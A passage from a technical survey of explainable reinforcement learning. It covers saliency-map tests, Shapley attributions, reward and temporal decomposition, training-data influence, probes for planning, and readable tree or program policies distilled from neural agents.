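People usually use these maps to learn about an agent's strategy, but they have to work out for themselves how the bright pixels relate to it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers did this. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, including their account of Pong, had such evidence.

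Some claims were hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Other claims were tested and supported. For example, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

Atrey and colleagues ran similar tests with Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets researchers move objects within the game. Moving objects avoids a weakness of blurring, which creates screens the game could never produce. They began with the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If an agent recognises tunnels, its saliency maps should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the wall of bricks and its tunnel sideways, the saliency did not follow. It weakened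 when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern.

This result weakens the interpretation of the saliency map more than the map itself. An agent may have learned a habit that works only for tunnels in one part of the screen, and a faithful map of that agent would change when the tunnel moved. The test also measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball. But a reader could not have told from the original map whether the agent had learned a general idea of tunnels or a local habit.

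Their next tests used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
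- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

All four changed the agent's total reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its pattern in the normal game. With a method that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so one accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the other. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important but did not show how the agent used it.

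An enemy's distance from the player also had little relation to its brightness in the Amidar maps, although viewers thought enemies became brighter as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between each enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from about −0.3 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are for exploring, and that explanations drawn from them need separate tests. For example, Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to explore the behavior of a weak Pac-Man agent. The maps suggested that the agent was not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards, which they could do without relying on the maps, and found that the agent was not penalized for being caught.

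### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Part of the confusion comes from asking what "matters" to an agent without saying what it matters for. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) addresses this with a framework called SVERL. Its current version explains three targets: behaviour, the probability that the agent takes an action; outcome, the return it actually collects; and prediction, an estimate of that return. The Shapley formula needs a separate function for each target. That function gives the target's value when the agent or the estimator knows only the features in a group C.

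For behaviour, the function is the average probability of action a over the states that agree with the known features of state s, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = E\left[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

For outcomes, it is the expected return when the agent acts on this partial knowledge:

$$\tilde{v}_s^\pi(C) = E_\mu\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The policy μ uses the averaged probabilities whenever the agent is in state s, and the original policy everywhere else. Any loss of return therefore comes from what the agent did not know in s. For predictions, the function averages the estimates instead of the actions:

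$$\hat{v}_s^\pi(C) = E\left[\hat{v}^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

Imagine an agent in a corridor with a prize at the right-hand end. A lamp shows whether the prize is worth 10 or 1, with equal odds, but the agent walks right regardless. The lamp is the only feature, so its Shapley value is simply the difference between knowing and not knowing what it shows. When it shows 10, and with no discounting, the results are:

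| Target | Lamp known | Lamp unknown | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of walking right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome: return collected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The lamp is highly informative about the prize but does not affect the agent's actions. An analyst who explained only the value function would give the lamp an attribution of 4.5 and might conclude that the agent relied on it. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied SHAP to value functions in this way. Those studies therefore explained forecasts of the return rather than the behaviour that produced it.

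Now suppose there is also a guaranteed prize of 4 at the left-hand end, and the agent goes left when the lamp shows 1. The estimated return is then 4, compared with 7 when the lamp is unknown, so the lamp's attribution for the prediction is −3. Without the lamp, the agent would go each way half the time and collect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 on average. The lamp therefore improves the outcome, with an attribution of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, even though it lowers the prediction.

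Noughts and crosses shows the opposite case, in which squares affect the outcome but not the predicted return. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every state and every square gets a prediction attribution of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, those two squares get the highest outcome attributions, because an agent that could not see them might not block and would then lose.

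Knowing more can also make an agent do worse. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that the destination had a negative outcome attribution before the agent picked up its passenger. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive to the destination too early.

SVERL fills in unknown features based on their correlation with the known ones, so a feature can get credit even if the policy ignores it. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that meets two road signs, one pointing right and marked 10 miles, the other pointing left and marked 2 miles. Even if the vehicle follows only the arrows, the arrow and the distance get equal credit for each turn, because either one identifies the sign. Filling in the distance independently of the arrow would avoid this, but *ReShap* (2026) warns that unrealistic inputs can make attributions unreliable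 for policies too.

The attributions are also hard to summarise for a whole policy. In the original corridor, the lamp's prediction attribution is 4.5 half the time and −4.5 the other half, so it averages to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that attributions for behaviour and predictions always average to zero over the states the agent visits, though outcome attributions need not. To get an overall measure, in their 2023 paper they hide a feature in every state instead of in just one, and measure how much return the agent loses. In a small grid where the agent had to turn at the right place, the horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 to the return and the vertical coordinate 0.64.

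People can misread the results even when the definitions are exact. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues swapped the contributions of the two coordinates when they interpreted the taxi game, a mistake they corrected two years later. They advise treating any explanation of why a feature received its score as a hypothesis to test, which is similar to Atrey and colleagues' advice about heatmaps.

### The cost of exact answers

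SVERL needs a value for every group of features, and each value is an average over the states. With n features and |S| states, the cost of one explanation is of the order of

$$2^n \times |S|$$

A small version of Minesweeper, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, requires about 11 billion terms, and Beechey and colleagues describe it as near the limit for exact calculation. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each group of features gives the agent a different policy, and the return of each policy has to be estimated.

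*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate these quantities. One network takes a state with some features masked and predicts the agent's action probabilities. Many states look identical once masked, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the behaviour function SVERL needs. Another network learns to output the Shapley values directly, weighting feature subsets as Kernel SHAP does. To explain outcomes, a further network estimates the return for any combination of state and hidden features. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through a network.

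The researchers checked the method on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. An error just under 0.01 would still put estimates off by almost 0.1 typically, which could change the order of features with similar scores.

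In larger versions of the game, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training for behaviour explanations settled after about two million updates in total. It took no longer with 36 features than with 24. This shows that training is stable, but nobody can calculate the true Shapley values at that size to check whether the explanations are right. The second network could have a low training error by reproducing the first one's mistakes.

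A simpler variant drops the first network and uses one randomly chosen matching state instead of each average. On the small game, it halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages. Estimation has made SVERL practical for games with a few dozen features, but large continuous state spaces remain difficult because the agent's experience covers them sparsely.

### Memory and hidden facts

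All these methods attribute an action to features of a state, but many agents depend on information that is not on the current screen. A single frame of Pong, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. Greydanus and colleagues' agents had a memory that carried information between frames, and the blur altered only the current frame. When the Pong map left the ball dark, the agent may already have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. This possibility is another reason to doubt that the agent was merely repeating a fixed series of moves.

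The researchers shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Even if memory matters most then, the experiment does not show what the memory contains.

Another solution is to make the past part of the state. In Beechey and colleagues' version of Mastermind, the agent sees all its earlier guesses and the clues it received, so each past clue is a feature that can receive its own attribution. The code has two letters, each A or B. After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. That clue gets positive attributions for behaviour and outcome because it narrows the choice. Its attribution for the prediction is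 negative because a clue of zero would have left only BB, guaranteeing a win on the next turn.

Empty rows on the board also count as features, so SVERL can attribute an action to the absence of something, which SARFA cannot. However, a longer history has more features and therefore requires more computation. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) attributes actions to whole steps instead. The task in its benchmark is to find the earliest visible step that committed an agent to a later action.

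Attribution over an agent's observations cannot credit facts the agent never observes. In Minesweeper, whether a move is safe depends on where the mines are, but they are hidden. SVERL gives the most credit to one opened square, whose number is the only clue that settles where the second mine is. This correctly answers a question about the agent's evidence, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent hit a mine would also need the mine's true position, which no attribution over the visible squares can supply.

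## How can one action in a long sequence be explained?

Attributions over an agent's observations also leave out the future outcomes that often explain its actions. For example, a delivery robot may turn away from its destination because it needs to recharge to finish the trip. A heatmap of its camera image might highlight the charger, but it could not show that recharging will let the robot complete the delivery.

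The agent's value function adds all the expected future rewards into one number, so a high value for turning away does not show which rewards are expected, or when. The agent's training history is also hard to examine because its own choices determine much of the data it learns from, whereas a classifier's training examples usually exist before training starts.

### Dividing the value by type of reward

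In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping different kinds of reward apart. The agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each type of reward c and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the analyst subtracts their values type by type. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and has learned these values:

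| Type of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Crash | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Fuel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 1.5 | +2.5 |

The vehicle goes left because of the crash risk, although going right would bring more progress and use less fuel. Without the crash-risk row, going right would score 1.5 higher than going left.

Some agents have so many types of reward that a full comparison is hard to take in. One that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. For the vehicle, the crash row is enough, since 4 is more than 1 + 0.5. They then add the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every listed advantage necessary. If an action has advantages of 3, 2 and 1 and disadvantages of 3.5 and 0.5, the short explanation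 lists only the advantages of 3 and 2 and the disadvantage of 3.5.

The parts are useful only if they describe the same future behavior. An earlier method learned each part independently, as if the agent would pursue only that reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world and found that the agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The value for gold was correct for an agent that would collect the gold, and the value for treasure was correct for one that would take the treasure. Taking the treasure ended the episode, but walking into the wall left both rewards available, so walking into the wall had the higher total at every step.

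Their own method first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total value in the next state s′. It then moves every part towards the value of that one action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \rightarrow r_c + \gamma \, Q_c(s', a^+)$$

They proved that, when the values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a network's errors fell almost to zero in the grid world, where they could calculate the correct values.

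The parts also exposed problems in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The designers had added shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning, for actions like slowing down and approaching the pad. The agent landed safely, but near the ground these rewards accounted for almost all of its preference for firing the main engine, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered, which the designers would want to know. With the independent method, some parts that could only be penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced this error, which nobody would have noticed in the total, to an interaction with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

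Reward decomposition requires a reward that is a sum of parts people can name, and an agent trained to estimate the value of each part separately. A chess program rewarded only for winning has no such parts. Comparing actions by these values explains a choice most directly when the agent picks the action with the highest total value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic agents. In these agents, the critic's values shape the actor during training but do not pick the action, so they are weaker evidence of why the agent made any single choice.

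### Dividing the value by time

Two actions can have similar values even though their rewards arrive at very different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each value with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each step:

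| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down only because the coins come sooner, which the two totals alone would not show.

The network needs one output for the reward at each coming step and a last one for all later rewards. A reward three steps from now is two steps away from the next state, so training moves each output towards the discounted value of the previous output, computed for the next state. The first output moves towards the reward the agent actually receives.

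Towers and colleagues added these outputs to existing Atari agents by retraining them. The new agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the retrained agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. Rewards in these agents' training were mostly 0 or 1, so each predicted reward is also the probability of receiving one. Predictions for the next two rewards had sharp peaks, while those for later rewards were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain.

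Subtracting one action's list from another's can also show that a choice hardly matters. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, and after that the two lists were almost the same. The agent would probably have fired a moment later anyway.

The lists can also be combined with a heatmap. Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to separate list entries for a Breakout screen. The ball stood out for the reward one step ahead, and the bricks stood out more for the reward 40 steps ahead. They note that this matches what people would expect, but they did not test it by moving the ball or the bricks, which is how Atrey and colleagues tested earlier maps.

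Averages also don't show how rewards at different steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent always scores exactly once, at either step 3 or step 4 with equal odds. Its list shows 0.5 at both steps. An agent with an independent 50% chance of scoring at each of those steps has the same list, although it may score twice or not at all. A cautious engineer would want to tell these agents apart.

The method needs access to the agent's training process and a horizon that is not too long, since predicting thousands of steps would take thousands of outputs. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping the steps, for instance predicting 30 rewards as six blocks of five. The predictions also show the size and timing of a reward but not the event that earns it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead predicts the expected outcomes at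 each step, both for the action the agent prefers and for the ones it rejects. People may still struggle to infer an agent's goal from such forecasts. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), users who saw them identified the goal only somewhat more often than chance.

### Trying the other action

Both decompositions describe the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. A counterfactual trajectory shows what would have followed from a different action. The analyst restores the state in a simulator, forces the other action once, lets the policy choose all later actions, and records the outcome. If the environment is partly random, the analyst repeats this many times.

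Suppose the vehicle at the obstacle crashes in 20 of 100 runs after going right and in 4 of 100 after going left. These runs support its estimates of crash risk. If the crash rates were equal, the table of values would still explain faithfully why the vehicle went left, but the choice would have been based on mistaken estimates. The average return over such runs estimates the true action value $q^\pi(s,a)$, so the analyst can check the agent's figure against it.

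The method requires a simulator that can return to the exact state, including anything stored in the agent's memory. A hospital cannot rerun a patient's treatment. It could instead use a learned model of how patients respond, but errors in that model would affect the explanation.

The result also depends on how the policy acts after the forced action. An agent that nearly always goes left has had little practice on the right, so it may drive badly there and make that side look more dangerous than it is. Someone who asks why the vehicle did not go right may be thinking of a sequence of actions, such as going right and then slowing down, in which case the analyst has to specify the later actions as well.

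*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* uses "counterfactual" in a slightly different sense. Its method guides the agent into a wider range of unfamiliar states and shows how the agent behaves there. This helps people judge whether an agent will cope with new conditions, but it does not compare two actions in one state. Other counterfactual methods look for a change to the state that would make the agent act differently, and Saulières notes that these are still under-represented in research on agents.

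### Tracing an action to training data

An explanation can also trace an action to the training experience that led the agent to choose it. This is simplest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) and does not act until training is over. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the trajectories whose removal from the training data would have changed the agent's choice.

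Testing every set of trajectories would take far too many training runs, so the researchers first group similar trajectories. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts these lists into about ten groups. Some groups correspond to recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava. The researchers then remove one group at a time, train a new agent on the rest, and compare its action with the original agent's. They attribute the action to the group whose removal changes it most. If several groups tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the data least.

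In a grid world with 60 trajectories divided into ten groups, removing one group changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states, depending on the group. Three of the groups received all the attributions. One decision to move right depended partly on a trajectory that never came near the agent's position, which a heatmap of the current state could not have shown.

The results for Seaquest are much harder to interpret. The new agent chose a different action 90% to 94% of the time, whichever group the researchers removed. The game has 18 possible actions, so two agents that acted at random would differ about 94% of the time. Much of the change may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from the missing trajectories. Removing one group cut the estimated return from the start of the game from 86 to 3, yet that group received only 3% of the attributions. The two groups with the most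 attributions, 57% between them, were those whose removal altered the data least, and removing either one slightly raised the estimated return.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work and found that its main technical claims held only partly, with the strongest support in the grid world. Attributing an action to a long trajectory is also vague, because the trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide trajectories into shorter segments of behaviour and attribute actions to those segments.

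### When the agent collects its own data

Removing data and retraining has a clear meaning only if the rest of the data stays the same. In online reinforcement learning, the agent alternates between acting and learning, so each experience affects later ones. Suppose a robot opens a door by chance and finds a reward in the room behind it. It then returns to the room hundreds of times and learns from each visit. If an analyst deletes only the first visit, the data still contains later visits that might never have happened without it.

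Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy on that batch. Within a round the batch is fixed. They score each record $z_i$ by comparing two gradients:

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

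Here L is the objective that training increases, f is the behaviour to explain, such as the log probability of an action, and j runs over the updates that use the record. If the gradient of f is (2, 1) and a record's gradient is (1, −1), their dot product is 1, so learning from that record makes the action more likely. A record with gradient (−1, 1) gives −1 and makes the action less likely.

They used these scores to follow how a simulated car learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to help, or another action had not, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one in question, which suggests that the agent had begun to take the situation into account. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise.

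When f was a stand-in for the return, the scores also identified records that made the agent worse. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, many of these records credited a bad action or penalized a good one. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by simulating many runs from the same state and action and comparing the results with the agent's estimates. When they filtered out harmful records in every round, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried several filter settings and reported the best. Filtering at random did worse than no filtering, so the scores are informative.

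They acknowledge that a score has no clear counterfactual meaning: it doesn't tell anyone what the final agent would do if it had never had the experience. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define exactly that quantity. For a record z, it is the change in f at the end of training if the agent skips z once and then continues, with all the consequences:

$$f(\theta_{\text{final without } z}) - f(\theta_{\text{final}})$$

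Retraining without each record would be far too slow, so one method estimates the effect of leaving a record out by following a small disturbance through all the later updates. Skipping a record alters both the weights from which the next update starts and the policy that collects the next batch. In Lunar Lander, two records in which the agent steadied the spacecraft looked harmful within their own round but turned out to be helpful over several rounds. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

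Liu and colleagues tested their estimates on two simulated walking robots. They removed groups of records, retrained the agents with freshly collected data, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. Estimates that ignored later updates had rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 with the actual effects. Accounting for later updates raised these to 0.19 and 0.22. Also accounting for the effect on data collection made almost no difference.

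That last result is surprising, because the agent's influence on its own data is the main reason the standard methods don't apply. However, the test covered only two rounds of training, so a change in the data had little time to build up. Over more rounds, a robot that never opens the door would differ more and more from one that does. Liu and colleagues say the effect need not be small everywhere. Correlations of about 0.2 are enough for useful filtering, and their filter cut the experience needed to match ordinary training by 43% on average. But correlations that low don't allow an investigator to name one past experience as the cause of an accident.

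### Does the agent have a plan to report?

People often explain an action by describing a plan, as in "I moved the chair to reach the shelf." Explaining an agent's action this way is faithful only if the agent represents its future actions internally and uses them to choose the present one. A list of expected rewards does not show that the agent has a plan, because an agent can predict rewards accurately without having worked out the actions that will earn them. It may have learned only that states like the present one tend to lead to high rewards.

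*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* looked for such plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves. Agents of this type had already behaved as if they planned ahead, but habits that happen to suit the puzzles could produce the same behaviour.

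The researchers adapted the concept method that Kim and colleagues developed for image classifiers, replacing visual concepts such as stripes with concepts that would help with planning. For example, an analyst can record the agent's activations early in a level and train a linear probe to predict the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a certain square. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about a future move. This does not prove that the agent has a plan, because the layout of the level may make the move predictable, and the agent may never use the information.

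To test whether the agent uses a route represented in its activations, an analyst can change the activations to represent a different route and see whether the agent takes it. The researchers found that the agent formed plans internally and that altering these plans steered its behaviour. They describe this as the first evidence not based on behaviour alone that a model-free agent can plan internally. The intervention resembles one in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a language model, and the evidence it provides has the same limits.

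For this agent, an explanation such as "it is walking around the box in order to push it left" can be checked against the agent's activations. An analyst can read the intended push from them before it happens, and can change the intended push to see whether the walk changes too. Sokoban makes this unusually easy because a plan consists of a few kinds of move on a small grid and the analyst knows in advance which concepts to look for. A robot or a language-model agent may represent its plans in terms that nobody has thought to probe for, or may not plan beyond its next few actions.

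## Can a trained policy be rewritten in a form people can read?

If a policy is a small decision tree or a short program, a reader can follow it from state to action without probing it. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained such a tree for Mountain Car, a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The tree's main rule is to accelerate left when the car is moving left and right when it is moving right.

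Researchers can train a readable policy directly, or train a neural network and then fit a readable surrogate that imitates it. Among papers published up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 that learn a policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate, half of which use decision trees. According to the survey, 12 of the 54 did not aim at readability.

A directly learned tree is faithful because it is the policy, while a surrogate is faithful to the network only to the extent that they behave alike. Engineers can also discard the network and use the surrogate as the agent, but then it has to perform well on its own.

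### Why plain imitation drifts

The simplest way to copy a network, called behaviour cloning, is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then train a decision tree to predict the actions from the states. If the network steers a car and always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no example of steering back from the edge. A tree that errs on only 1% of steps has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 steps. Once a small error moves the car towards the edge, the tree has no examples to imitate and is likely to make worse mistakes.

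The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm runs the student policy and records the states it reaches. It then adds those states to the training data, along with the actions the original network would take in them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger produced better copies than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

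### VIPER

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some hardly matter and others end the game. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added the cost of a mistake. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Ask the network for the right action in each state.
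3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a training set from the whole collection in which costly states appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in a separate test. The weight of a state in step 3 is the gap between the network's value for the state and its value for the worst action there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

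A state whose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 gets a weight of 0.1, while one whose actions are worth 10 and −10 gets a weight of 20 and is therefore 200 times as likely to enter the training set. This concentrates the tree's limited number of tests on states where a wrong action does more harm. But the weight is based on the worst action, so it is still 20 for a state with three actions worth 10, 9.9 and −10, even if the tree's only mistake would be to pick 9.9 instead of 10.

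Bastani and colleagues reported these results:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and six times as many for a perfect score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

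Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. When they checked the tree for simplified Pong, the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one node at the top of the tree to handle that case, and the software then proved that the tree never loses. Neural networks are rarely so easy to repair. However, the original network did not fail from that position, so anyone reading the tree to find the network's faults would have been misled.

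Researchers usually judge a surrogate by how often it chooses the same action as the network, but this measure can also mislead. *ReShap* compared two surrogates of one network in Lunar Lander. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the network's return. The tree evidently missed some actions that mattered, despite its higher agreement.

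### Is a tree with hundreds of nodes readable?

The 769-node tree for Pong has 384 tests and 385 leaves. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so a reader can trace any single move in at most 16 comparisons. To understand the whole policy, the reader would have to take in 385 rules, one for each leaf. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable because people cannot carry out the computations themselves. This objection is right about the Pong policy as a whole, but too strict for a single move.

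Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately, without human readers. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of tracing a decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy in plain Python, with no hidden array operations. A linear policy, for instance, becomes a few lines of multiplication and addition. Without this step, policies with very different numbers of parameters got almost the same score.

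They applied the method to policies drawn from about 40,000 copies of trained networks. The copies included trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to trace than neural networks, but a small network could be shorter to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The form with the best balance of readability and return was a small neural network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

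Kohler and colleagues criticise the common practice of counting nodes, because a reader tracing one action visits only some of them. Their own measures don't account for whether the reader can understand what each node tests. A test of "vertical speed" takes about the same time and space as a test of "feature 13", although the reader can understand only the first.

Many large trees have more leaves than they need. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let copied trees grow to 1,024 leaves and then cut them back. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least used ones, and tests the agent again. If the return falls too far, it restores them and tries smaller cuts, because a rarely used node may prevent a crash. For cart-pole, six leaves were enough to keep the full score. In a version of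 Lunar Lander with continuous engine control, the average return was 236 with 1,024 leaves and 206 with 32, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task, though returns varied widely between episodes.

Half-cheetah was harder for the tree, which scored 5,023 even before pruning, compared with the network's 8,898. Each leaf holds one fixed action, so the tree needs a great many leaves to approximate smooth movement. Ringer and Tokic note that they have not yet asked people whether the pruned trees are easier to understand.

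### Training a tree directly

Training a tree from the start would avoid the mismatch between network and copy, but gradient descent doesn't suit trees because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action, which makes the gradient zero. Searching through all possible trees is also impractical for large problems, because finding the best one is generally NP-hard (*SPOT*, 2025) and no known method does it efficiently.

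Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, uses all-or-nothing tests when the agent acts, but computes gradients as if each test were a smooth curve. PPO can then train the tree. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since nobody needs it to read the finished policy. The trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 292 for trees of depth 8 that the researchers copied from trained networks. Higher scores are better:

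| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL matched the network on cart-pole and came close on Acrobot, but failed badly on Lunar Lander. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree suggests that a small tree can land the spacecraft, at least with continuous control, so SYMPOL may have failed because a good tree is hard to find rather than because trees can't represent a good policy.

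Reading one of SYMPOL's trees revealed a fault that was not visible in its score. In a small grid world, the agent had to get past lava to a goal that was always in the top right corner, and it succeeded every time. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by looking at their weights. After being retrained with random positions, the SYMPOL agent recognised the goal and walked to it.

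### Policies as programs

A program can do arithmetic that a tree of simple tests can only approximate. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved like it. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to settings not seen in training.

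Language models can now write such programs without a network to imitate. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model revised Python programs after each attempt, and the programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with PPO on six Atari games. The programs scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps, while PPO scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The scores come from the best episode of each run, so they may overstate typical performance.

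One revision shows how readable these policies can be. An early program for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to

$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + 5 \, v_{\text{ball}}$$

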